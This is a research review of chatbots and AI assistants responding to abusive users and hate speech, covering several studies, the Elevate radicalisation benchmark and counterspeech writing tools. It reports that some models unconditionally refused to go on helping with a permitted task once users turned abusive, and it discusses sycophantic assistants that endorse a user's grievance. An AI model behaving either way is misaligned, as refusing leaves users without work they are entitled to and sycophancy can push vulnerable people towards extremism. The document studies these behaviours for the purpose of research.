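Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, cite that warning and ask which replies would be better. They searched 600,000 conversations with American customers and found abuse in about 5%. They condensed the abuse into 109 typical remarks, from "Are you gay?" to crude insults, and sent these to 17 systems in summer 2018. The systems included Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana, along with five adult chatbots that supplied examples of bad replies.

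The researchers then asked 472 crowd workers how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 1, for eight of the twelve kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.480 |
| Silence | No reply | 0.445 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime", when a user asks the assistant to talk dirty | 0.429 |
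| Telling the user off | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.423 |
| Changing the subject | "We were discussing you, not me." | 0.414 |
| Playing along | "That's right, I am a woman bot." | 0.408 |
| Flirtation | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.344 |
| Retaliation | An insult in return | 0.341 |

Men, women and people in every age group liked polite refusal best. It led retaliation by about 0.7 standard deviations but silence by only about 0.2. The commercial assistants seldom refused politely. Alexa did so 2% of the time and Cortana 17%, and they more often played along, joked or claimed not to know the answer.

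Ratings also depended on the remark and the rater. For replies to sexualised insults, the category closest to hate speech, telling the user off rose to third place, behind polite refusal and silence. Raters aged 25 to 34 rated jokes second highest, while those over 45 rated them lowest. These age comparisons are based on only 190 people.

The raters were judging somebody else's conversation, and Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge that the ultimate aim is to stop the abuse. They discuss an experiment by Chin and Yi (2019), who compared avoidance, empathy and counterattack by recording how users felt after each. The hope was that an emotion such as guilt would eventually make people stop. Chin, Molefi and Yi ran a further experiment with 98 participants, reported in *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020), and found that people felt guiltier and less angry after empathetic replies than after avoidance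 or counterattack.

This is some evidence for empathy, but Cercas Curry and Rieser point out that Chin and Yi's participants abused the assistant because the researchers had told them to. Someone who feels guilty about insulting an assistant on instruction might feel no guilt about an insult he meant.

Assistants have improved greatly since 2018, but they still differ widely in how they treat abusive users. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent eight models the same series of five messages. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, such as help with code or a piece of writing. The user then became frustrated, insulted the assistant and finally abused it at length, while still wanting help with the same task. Each model had 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese.

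By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had unconditionally refused to continue in 24 of the 48 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. The other four models never did. Of these, Grok 4.5 still did some work on a task in 44 conversations and GPT-5.5 in 38. Claude Opus 4.8 did some work in only eight and Claude Fable 5 in seven, although both always told the user that help remained available.

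The models also differed in whether they mentioned the abuse. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone or behaviour in 47 conversations. Gemini never did, and typically just announced that it was leaving, so the user might not learn that the abuse was the reason.

Guey and colleagues used scripted messages, so the models' replies had no effect on the insults that followed. The study therefore measured how the models respond but couldn't test which response would calm a real user. Three other language models labelled the replies, and their labels matched human coders' well for outright refusals but less well for milder kinds of withdrawal.

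An insult aimed at one assistant, like a child's "I hate you," targets an individual rather than a group, so it is not hate speech. The harder case is a user who is civil to the chatbot but hateful about someone else.

### Debunking antisemitic conspiracy theories

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by ADL, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report an experiment with people inclined to believe such theories. In January 2025, they surveyed 2,432 Americans online, split about evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Participants rated six antisemitic conspiracy theories from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). About half, 1,224 people, rated at least one theory above 50 and went on to the experiment.

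The most popular theory was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The least popular was that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated, though more than one person in ten rated it above 50. Most of the believers did not express a general dislike of Jews. Only 266 of the 1,224 gave a score below 50 when rating how favourably they viewed Jews on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

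Each participant described in their own words the theory they had rated highest and the evidence they saw for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated how confident they were that it was true. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions.

Some participants discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue against it. A control group talked to the same model about the pros and cons of working from home. A third group did the same, but then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message gave no reasons.

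The debunking chatbot's unusually bold instructions included the theory, the participant's rating of it and the participant's explanation. They told the model to avoid flattery, use simple language and make the strongest case it could, without assuming that a forceful argument would alienate people. The last instruction was "Mostly focus on the facts rather than the scolding people."

In the talk *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand, one of the researchers, gives examples of the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot told people who thought that Jews control the media that most major media owners are not Jewish and that Fox and MSNBC contradict each other every day. It told people who worried about the Rothschild and Soros families that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the Walmart heirs are richer. On the Holocaust, it cited the Nazis' own records, transport logs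 and censuses from before and after the war.

Some of the arguments were weaker. One was that Jews make up less than 0.2% of the world's population, which does little to rebut a theory about a small, secretive group. The experiment shows that the arguments changed people's minds, but not that all of them were sound.

The table gives the difference in points between the debunking group and each other group. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how large or small the true difference could be.

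| Outcome | Compared with the control group | Compared with the bare verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the conspiracy theory | −13.1 (−15.7 to −10.5) | −9.3 (−12.1 to −6.4) |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | +1.0 (−0.6 to +2.5) | +0.5 (−1.0 to +1.9) |
| Favourability towards Jews, the 266 who began below 50 | +7.3 (+3.5 to +11.2) | +6.1 (+2.1 to +10.0) |

Confidence fell by 0.64 standard deviations compared with the control group, a medium-to-large effect. Rabb and colleagues compare this with falls of 12.3 and 16.8 points in earlier experiments on theories about topics such as aliens and the Kennedy assassination. Antisemitic theories were therefore about as easy to debunk as the others, despite their links to prejudice.

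Average confidence in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4, so the typical participant still thought the theory was probably true after the conversation. The effect was somewhat smaller among those who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories in general and those who viewed Jews least favourably. It did not differ significantly by political party or by whether participants wrote anything openly antisemitic to the chatbot.

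The comparison with the bare verdict is especially useful for counterspeech because many replies to hate speech do little more than label a post hateful or dangerous. Judging from the figures, the verdict lowered confidence by only about four points. Part of the difference may come from attention, since the verdict was a brief message and the debunking was a conversation. Even so, a label alone probably won't do much to change a believer's mind.

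Rabb and colleagues also use the bare verdict to rule out that participants just gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the verdict made the study's purpose obvious but changed little. The reasoning is good but incomplete, because somebody who has just lost an argument in a conversation has a stronger reason to concede a few points than somebody who has read an unexplained verdict.

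### Changes in attitude and how long they lasted

Participants came to believe fewer falsehoods about Jews, but their favourability towards Jews rose by only about one point on average, which could easily have been chance. Among the 266 who had started out unfavourable, the average rise was 7.3 points, or 25% of their starting score. That implies their average score rose from about 29 to about 36, which is still unfavourable.

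The researchers had planned to examine whether the effect depended on people's initial attitudes, so this result is more credible than one found by searching through subgroups. It is also plausible, since people who already like Jews have little reason to change their opinion after learning that Jews don't run the media. But with 266 people across three conditions, each condition had only about 90, and the confidence interval includes gains of less than four points.

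Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories help cause prejudice, because debunking the theories reduced it. This may be right, but the chatbot could also have improved attitudes directly. One of its arguments was that George Soros's foundations have given away more than $32 billion. After reading this, participants might think better of Soros, and perhaps of Jews, even if they still believed that Soros manipulates world events.

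The researchers contacted everyone again about five weeks later, and 896 of the 1,224 participants answered. Average confidence in the debunking group was 70.3, so about 80% of the original fall remained. That figure overstates how much of the chatbot's effect lasted, because the control group had also become less confident. The researchers had selected people for their high ratings, and some of them had probably given an unusually high answer when first asked. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the chatbot's effect survived.

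The researchers give a similar estimate, 53%, for favourability among participants who had initially viewed Jews unfavourably. Both estimates come from using each person's immediate change to predict their change five weeks later, rather than from comparing the randomly assigned groups. When the researchers compared the groups, they still found a significant difference in conspiracy belief, but no significant difference in favourability. The conversation therefore had some lasting effect on conspiracy belief, but it is uncertain whether it had a lasting effect on favourability.

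No one measured what participants did afterwards. Foote and colleagues measured behaviour after private conversations with a chatbot on Reddit and found no significant change. The two results are compatible, because a 13-point change in a belief might not visibly affect what someone posts. Also, many of the comments that moderators had removed on Reddit were insults and threats, which a chatbot can't debunk the way it can a claim about who owns the media.

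The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and most people with such beliefs will never ask a chatbot to argue with them. Rabb and colleagues have put a debunking chatbot on a public website, and suggest building similar ones into search engines and social media or having trusted people recommend them. They also warn that believers may see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy, and suggest being open about its goals and instructions.

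### Whether facts or rapport change minds

A polite, patient chatbot that argues with evidence could persuade users because of the evidence, because they feel heard, or because they defer to a source that seems neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults named a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with a chatbot, which was built on GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second.

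The researchers told some participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. They also instructed the chatbot to inform people without trying to persuade them, or to keep its answers short, which roughly halved their length. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect.

Only one change made the chatbot much less effective at reducing belief, a "no facts" version that could still say the theory was false but had to persuade people without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. The researchers also had language models rate each conversation for 16 strategies. Larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. Participants' own explanations also pointed to factual argument.

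This is strong evidence that facts are necessary for changing conspiracy beliefs, but weaker evidence that rapport is unimportant. Costello and colleagues aimed for about 150 participants in each version of the first experiment, enough to reliably detect a halving of the effect, and most versions had between 127 and 164. They could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. They also never tested a chatbot that gave the same facts rudely or coldly. Calling the conversation a debate changes what participants expect, but the chatbot may have been just as courteous as before.

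Even so, the result fits the other evidence about factual claims. Participants in the Civilbot study rated cognitive replies higher than affective ones, and Boissin and colleagues found that a chatbot's arguments worked just as well when the chatbot posed as an expert.

In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a single message worked without any conversation, as long as the model tailored it to the person's reasons. The advantage of a private exchange may therefore come more from learning at the start what the user believes and why than from going back and forth. A bot replying publicly on X usually lacks that information because it receives only the hateful post.

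Those reasons vary widely. Rabb and colleagues counted the claims that participants made in support of each antisemitic theory. For the "Great Replacement", which they tested as the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing America's population to win elections, 60% of the claims came from only one person each. A prewritten correction could address the few popular claims but would miss most of the others. This supports tailoring replies more strongly than any of Cima and colleagues' ratings do, but it supports tailoring them to the argument a person makes, which does not require searching through his old comments.

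Evidence from political conversations also suggests that what a bot says matters more than how warm it is, but this evidence is weaker. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some people talked to a bot that represented the other political side, while others discussed cats and dogs with a bot. A language model scored 4,012 of these conversations. It gave the political bots 2.83 out of 5 for contradicting stereotypes, compared with 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs bots. The differences in empathy and friendliness were less consistent.

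A conversation about cats probably contradicted few political stereotypes. The comparison shows that something in the political conversations reduced hostility, and that extra friendliness probably wasn't the main cause. It doesn't show whether the same content would have worked without a friendly manner, because the researchers did not vary content and manner separately.

Good evidence also supports an approach that relies less on facts. Foote and colleagues describe field experiments by Kalla and Broockman, in which canvassers had short, non-judgemental conversations with people and exchanged personal stories. Prejudice fell and stayed lower for months. The most important technique was telling people about the experience of a member of the group they disliked.

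These findings may be compatible. Evidence can contradict the belief that Jews planned the 9/11 attacks, but someone who just feels uncomfortable around immigrants may have no claim to correct. The small overall change in favourability in Rabb and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, because removing a false belief did little to change most people's feelings. None of the experiments on conspiracy theories tested whether a chatbot can use other people's stories as well as a canvasser can.

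### Grievances brought to ordinary assistants

The debunking chatbots had instructions to argue with their users, but ordinary assistants usually don't. A user who blames a minority for his troubles may be looking for sympathy, and if the assistant tends to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, it may encourage him.

The Christchurch Call Foundation built a benchmark called Elevate to test for this in 11 chatbots. The foundation grew out of the response to the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman streamed on Facebook. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, said in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that most earlier safety tests had looked at whether chatbots help people plan attacks, make propaganda or develop weapons. Her team wanted to examine an earlier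 stage, when a person's motivation to harm others is still developing.

*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes a way to test chatbots. The researchers write opening messages like those a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send, such as messages that praise a terrorist attack or justify violence as an answer to a grievance. They base the messages on public information about extremists and have a panel of experts check how realistic they are. Some of the experts work directly with people leaving violent movements. A simulated user then holds a conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation.

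A chatbot that handles the first message well may do worse later in the conversation. Windeler and Rice cite studies in which safeguards broke down and sycophancy became more common as conversations went on. Although a longer conversation lets a debunking chatbot answer more objections, it also gives a persistent user more chances to win the chatbot's agreement.

Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user mainly wants information, and the chatbot has to recognize when to refuse or leave something out. In "expression" scenarios, the user mainly wants to air a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making them more extreme. To meet the baseline scoring requirement, the chatbot must avoid "ideological escalation", which rules out endorsing extremist ideas or introducing them unprompted.

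A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges think it did. The foundation did not require a unanimous verdict because people disagree about where the danger begins. Somebody who complains bitterly about immigrants may be moving toward violence, but he is much more likely to be venting. Rice told Jankowicz that this disagreement appeared both in the workshops that shaped the criteria and among the people who judged the conversations. She also said she did not expect the first version to be perfect.

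Majority voting is a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it doesn't show how close the vote was. A reply that every judge condemned and one that narrowly failed each count as one failure. This difference matters to a developer deciding what to change, because fixing the narrow failure might mean lecturing many harmless users. Civilbot's participants were already uneasy when it rebuked people for mild opinions.

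Avoiding escalation is also a lower standard than counterspeech. A chatbot could meet it by refusing to discuss the subject, which may be the right response to a user who wants help glorifying a massacre. Refusing seems less wise when a user asks whether the Rothschilds control the banks, because it leaves him with whatever he has already read and might even look like proof that the subject is forbidden. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that relevant evidence would help him more, and the evidence worked even when their chatbot did not set out to persuade anyone.

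Grievances are harder to answer because part of what the user says may be true. For example, a man who blames immigrants for his unemployment may really have lost his job. The chatbot can take the loss seriously and still dispute his explanation, which combines the sympathy he may want with the facts that seem to change beliefs. But this is only an inference from studies of other people. The participants in the debunking experiments were discussing theories in a survey, and an unemployed man alone with a chatbot may be in a very different state of mind.

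Elevate can't show whether such a reply would help, because its simulated users have no beliefs to change. Slachmuijlder, in *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, is hopeful that chatbots could help people leave extremism, as long as trained professionals remain central to the work. To study the much larger number of users who hold a hateful belief but pose no danger, researchers could adapt Rabb and colleagues' experiment. They could assign some of these users to an ordinary assistant with no special instructions and others to a debunking chatbot or an unrelated conversation, then compare their beliefs a month later. That would show whether the assistants people already use weaken such beliefs, strengthen them or do neither.

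## AI that helps a person write the reply

The assistants that people bring their grievances to can also help people reply to hate speech. The assistant suggests arguments or a draft, and a person decides what to say and posts it. Civilbot's declarations of solidarity struck some readers as hollow because a machine had nothing at stake. The main argument for assistance over an autonomous bot is that a person can mean such words and takes a risk by posting them. But that person also has to find the time to write and then deal with the response.

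### What stops people from replying

For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed ten activists who had answered hate speech for two to ten years. They also surveyed 342 ordinary social media users, nearly all in the United States. About 70% of the users had responded to hate speech at some point, if only with a downvote, but just 8% did so often.

The survey asked the 330 people who had seen hate speech online why they had sometimes chosen not to respond. Most (73%) said they didn't think responding would have any impact, and 31% didn't want to make people angry or receive hateful messages. Fewer said they didn't know what to say (22%), didn't have time (21%) or couldn't put what they wanted to say into words (17%).

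A writing aid mainly helps with the less common obstacles to replying. A better draft may change the mind of someone who thinks replying is pointless, but only if she thinks the wording was the problem. It also won't necessarily protect her from threats.

People who reply to hate speech also have to find posts to answer. One activist spent up to two hours looking for threads where a reply seemed worthwhile, and another wanted AI to find hate speech more efficiently. Some survey participants worried that any reply would lead the platform to show the hateful post to more people.

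### The help people want and what they fear

In the survey, 58% thought a tool that suggests facts would be useful, more than chose any other writing aid. The activists generally wanted to stay in control of the reply, while ordinary users were more willing to let AI handle the whole reply. Some wanted AI to reply for them anonymously so that nobody could retaliate, but this would also remove the personal risk that makes a human reply meaningful.

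Both groups worried about authenticity. One activist thought a reply would lose all credibility if readers discovered that a bot had written it. A survey participant wanted any reply to be entirely their own work, "because it's something I stand up for". An activist in Cameroon doubted that models trained on Western data would understand hate speech there.

Others worried about what AI would do to the people using it. One activist compared AI counterspeech to online petitions, which let people feel they have done their part. Another participant rather liked the idea of blaming the AI if a reply went wrong. Mun and colleagues argue that tools should instead encourage users to take responsibility for what they post.

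The survey took place in August 2023, when fewer people were used to writing with AI, so some of this reluctance may have faded. But the objection about authenticity doesn't depend on how well a model writes, and a more fluent draft could make it easier for people to post something they don't really mean.

### CounterQuill's lesson and joint writing

*CounterQuill* (Ding, Ping et al., 2024) aims to help people write replies to hate speech in their own voice. The tool begins with a lesson on what hate speech is, how a post can imply it without slurs, and why an empathetic reply might work. The lesson ends with a short quiz.

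In the next step, brainstorming, the user highlights the group under attack in yellow and the demeaning part of the post in green, and the software compares these choices with a stored answer. One post told independent women that they would all settle down and marry because their "instinct" would kick in. After comparing her highlights with the software's, a participant realised that the post was about women in general and that the remark about instinct was part of the attack.

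The user then answers two questions, one about the stereotype behind the post and one about how the post might make a member of the group feel. These answers, in the user's own words, become the first draft. The user can then select a sentence and ask the AI to correct its grammar, make it more empathetic or rewrite it in some other way.

Twenty people tried both CounterQuill and ChatGPT, half starting with one and half with the other. All had used AI writing tools and answered hate speech before. Both tools ran on GPT-3.5, so a better model can't explain the difference in the results.

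| Average rating by the writers | ChatGPT | CounterQuill |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in writing counterspeech | 3.29 | 6.18 |
| Satisfaction with the reply | 4.00 | 6.47 |
| Willingness to share it online | 3.53 | 6.29 |
| Effort | 2.53 | 3.82 |
| Frustration | 3.06 | 1.47 |

The first three ratings are out of 7, and all five differences are statistically significant. The ratings appear to come from only 17 of the 20 participants, because 20 people giving whole-number ratings can't produce an average of 6.29 or 3.53.

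CounterQuill took about 30 minutes to use, compared with nine for ChatGPT. Having a lesson, passing a quiz and spending longer on the task may well make people feel more confident, even if their replies are no better. Participants had also received a tutorial video about CounterQuill beforehand, so they could probably guess which tool the researchers hoped would do better.

It is unclear which stage helped most. People who used CounterQuill first had already taken the lesson when they turned to ChatGPT, and Ding and colleagues found that the order made no significant difference. The lesson may not have been enough by itself, but with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of the lesson.

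The claims about ownership are weaker. Ding and colleagues conclude that working harder on a reply gave people a stronger sense that it was theirs, and that this made them more willing to post it. But they inferred ownership from satisfaction and willingness to post instead of measuring it. The argument is circular because it uses willingness to post as both evidence of ownership and a result of it.

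The interviews support the claim more directly. Participants liked being able to keep most of their draft and ask for help with a sentence or two. One described the reply as the work of "CounterQuill and me together". Another said they wouldn't post any of ChatGPT's suggestions, even if it offered ten, because the suggestions were "too AI-like".

### A quicker tool in the browser

*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* tests a browser tool that helps write replies without giving the user a lesson first. The user pastes in the hateful comment and has to add an idea, some wording or a personal perspective. They also choose a length and a formal or familiar style, and say whether they are replying as a target or an ally. Llama 3.3 then writes three suggestions, which the user can edit and copy, but the tool never posts anything itself.

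The researchers recruited ten participants aged 23 to 32 through their own networks. Only three had written counterspeech before. Each participant chose three of eight hateful messages and answered them unaided, then answered the same three with the tool. Five participants also talked through what they were doing and gave a short interview.

Participants mostly agreed that the assisted replies reflected their views, that they had taken an active part in the writing, and that they stood behind the result. They were less sure that the replies sounded like them. One participant felt fully responsible for a reply because the idea was their own, though they hadn't written every sentence. The researchers did not ask these questions about the unaided replies, so the ratings can't show how much agency the tool took away. Willingness to post, which they asked about in both rounds, rose for four people,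 fell for two and stayed the same for four.

The main complaint was about stock expressions of empathy. One participant disliked "textbook phrases" such as "I understand where you're coming from" because the participant didn't understand. Users who asked for a witty, sarcastic or factual reply often didn't get one, because the model's instructions required it to show an understanding of the poster's feelings, even over the user's wishes. The instructions also banned new facts and statistics, to stop the model from making them up.

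The ban is a sensible precaution, but it rules out the help that Mun and colleagues' participants wanted most. A tool could instead take its facts from documents that the user can check, as Damo and colleagues' system does. Not everyone disliked the emphasis on empathy, though. One participant worried that their angry replies gave people a bad impression of their group, and thought the tool would help them be nicer.

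Nine of the ten participants took longer with the tool, though the researchers had expected it to save time. The average time per reply rose by 54%, from 2.52 minutes to 3.88. The true difference may be larger, because participants had already answered the same messages once without the tool and should have been quicker the second time. But the tool was new to them, and they might speed up with practice.

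### How readers rated the assisted replies

About a week later, participants rated replies by other people in the study, without knowing how posters or targets would react to them. Four people rated each reply from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Unaided | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.11 | 3.98 |
| Lack of toxicity | 3.87 | 4.20 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.28 |
| Specificity | 3.69 | 3.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.29 | 3.60 |

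The assisted replies scored higher on every quality, but everyone wrote them second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The raters also agreed very little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.02 to 0.31).

The rise in empathy scores mainly confirms that the model followed its instructions. It was told to show an understanding of the hateful poster's feelings, and the raters were told to look for this in almost the same words. This is also a different kind of empathy from the one that worked in Hangartner and colleagues' experiment on Twitter, where the replies drew attention to the people the post had hurt. A target of hate speech might not like seeing a stranger sympathise with the person attacking her.

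These ratings are the only evidence from readers in the studies of writing aids described here. The other evidence concerns the writer's experience, and no participant posted an assisted reply in a real thread. Writers working unaided also tend to favour their own longer and more empathetic replies, so their satisfaction is a poor substitute for a reader's opinion.

### Better drafts but no greater willingness to post

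The largest experiment on AI-assisted counterspeech concerns scepticism about vaccines, not hate speech. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, randomly assigned 550 people to write replies alone or with one of three kinds of help from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People with help could either chat freely with the model, use buttons such as "Give me a hint", or ask for a rewrite once they had finished a draft.

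All three kinds of help made people think their replies were more effective, with average ratings between 5.98 and 6.16 out of 7, compared with 5.69 for people who wrote alone. But people with help felt the tone was less their own, rating it between 5.74 and 5.83, compared with 6.28. They mostly still felt the reply expressed their own thoughts. Only the group that chatted freely with the model rated this significantly lower than people who wrote alone.

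AI help made no significant difference to how willing people were to post their replies (p = 0.46). With about 130 people in each group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain of one point on the seven-point scale. Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI help could get more people to speak up, because those who rated their reply as more effective were also more willing to post it. But people who are keen to post may think better of what they have written. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is a better test of the suggestion, and doesn't support it.

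This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ding and colleagues, who found a large rise in willingness to post. They compared CounterQuill with ChatGPT and had no condition in which people wrote alone. CounterQuill could make people much more willing to post than ChatGPT does and still be no better than writing alone.

In the vaccine experiment, people asked for a hint or for the AI to make their draft more substantial in 86% of the writing sessions with buttons. Rewriting made replies longer and added factual claims, but rarely changed the kind of argument. Li and colleagues caution that empathy or moral arguments may matter more in replies to hate speech. Even so, the requests for more substance fit the preference for facts in Mun and colleagues' survey.

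### Tone and authenticity for people with an audience

A reply that sounds wrong can hurt people who earn a living from their audience. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Creators in the Fight Against Online Hate*, interviewed 15 content creators on Chinese social media who had from about 1,500 to more than two million followers. Many of the attacks they described were about things like their wealth or appearance, so not all were hate speech.

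The interviewer described three imaginary tools to the creators: one that replied by itself, one that helped the creator draft a reply, and one that invited bystanders to step in. Nearly all the creators found the idea of an autonomous bot in their comments strange. One imagined a hostile commenter responding, "Hiding behind AI? Come say it yourself." Some thought a bot might calm a factual dispute as a neutral mediator, or help with large numbers of comments. But they worried that people would treat the bot's words as their own.

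The creators preferred the drafting tool, mainly because it could help them turn an angry first reaction into a considered reply. They wanted to choose the tone, including whether to be kind or hit back. One worried that everyone's replies would end up sounding the same. Another didn't want suggestions to appear inside the comment box, where they might displace the creator's own words.

The creators also disagreed about what makes a reply authentic. Several thought that followers want to hear from the creator and would feel let down by an automatic reply. The creator with over two million followers thought that even a quick, AI-assisted apology would feel like real attention to the recipient. That may be true, but probably only while the recipient doesn't know that AI helped write it.

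Some creators doubted that empathy would work. One argued that someone who bothers to write a hateful comment wants it to hurt, so hearing that it did won't make them delete it. Another thought that openly saying a comment hurt would seem too direct in China and might provoke the commenter further. A drafting tool that always suggests empathy would be of little use to either creator.

The creators were reacting to descriptions of tools, and might have felt differently after using real ones. They pointed out that even with a drafting tool, they would still have to read and answer each comment, which takes longer than deleting it. A trial would probably have confirmed this drawback. One creator also feared that after putting effort into a reply, she would care about the result and find it harder to leave the argument.

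### Who bears the risk

People who post replies drafted with AI still face the risks of replying. In *Behind the Counter*, Ping (2024) reports that women, younger people and people who regularly see hate speech are more reluctant to reply because they fear public exposure and retaliation. Ping also found that having been a target of online hate was a key reason for replying often. A tool that made replying easier might therefore appeal most to people who have already suffered abuse, and expose them to more of it.

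People who help victims of abuse consider whether to reply at all before they think about wording. In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with five organisations that deal with online abuse of women. Participants wanted to know how old a post was, how many people had seen it and how many followers the poster had. They used this information to decide whether a reply was worth the risk to their own safety, and whether answering an old post would just bring it new attention.

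The same information affected their choice of tone. Some favoured sarcasm or shaming for a poster with a large audience, but a kinder reply for a young person who might be drifting towards extremism. Neither CounterQuill nor the browser tool prompts users for this information. Both are designed on the assumption that the user should reply, though the most useful advice might sometimes be to report the post without replying.

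In one focus group, young survivors of gender-based violence agreed unanimously that readers should know when AI has produced a reply. It's less clear what a label should say when a person supplied the idea and edited the draft. Even if European law requires no notice, readers may suspect AI when a reply contains the stock phrases that the browser tool's users disliked, and then doubt that the sender meant it.

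An autonomous bot is better suited to work that doesn't depend on a person's sincerity, such as repeatedly posting a sourced correction under the same false claim. A person's involvement matters more when the reply supports someone targeted by hate speech, but that person may need more help after posting the reply than before. Some of Mun and colleagues' participants wanted AI to deal with the abuse they got in response, and none of the writing tools tested here does that.

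Researchers could test whether the benefits of assistance outweigh its drawbacks by randomly assigning experienced volunteers to write replies with or without a tool and letting them post what they write. They would need to record how posters, targets and bystanders respond, how much abuse the volunteers receive, and how many are still replying a few months later.
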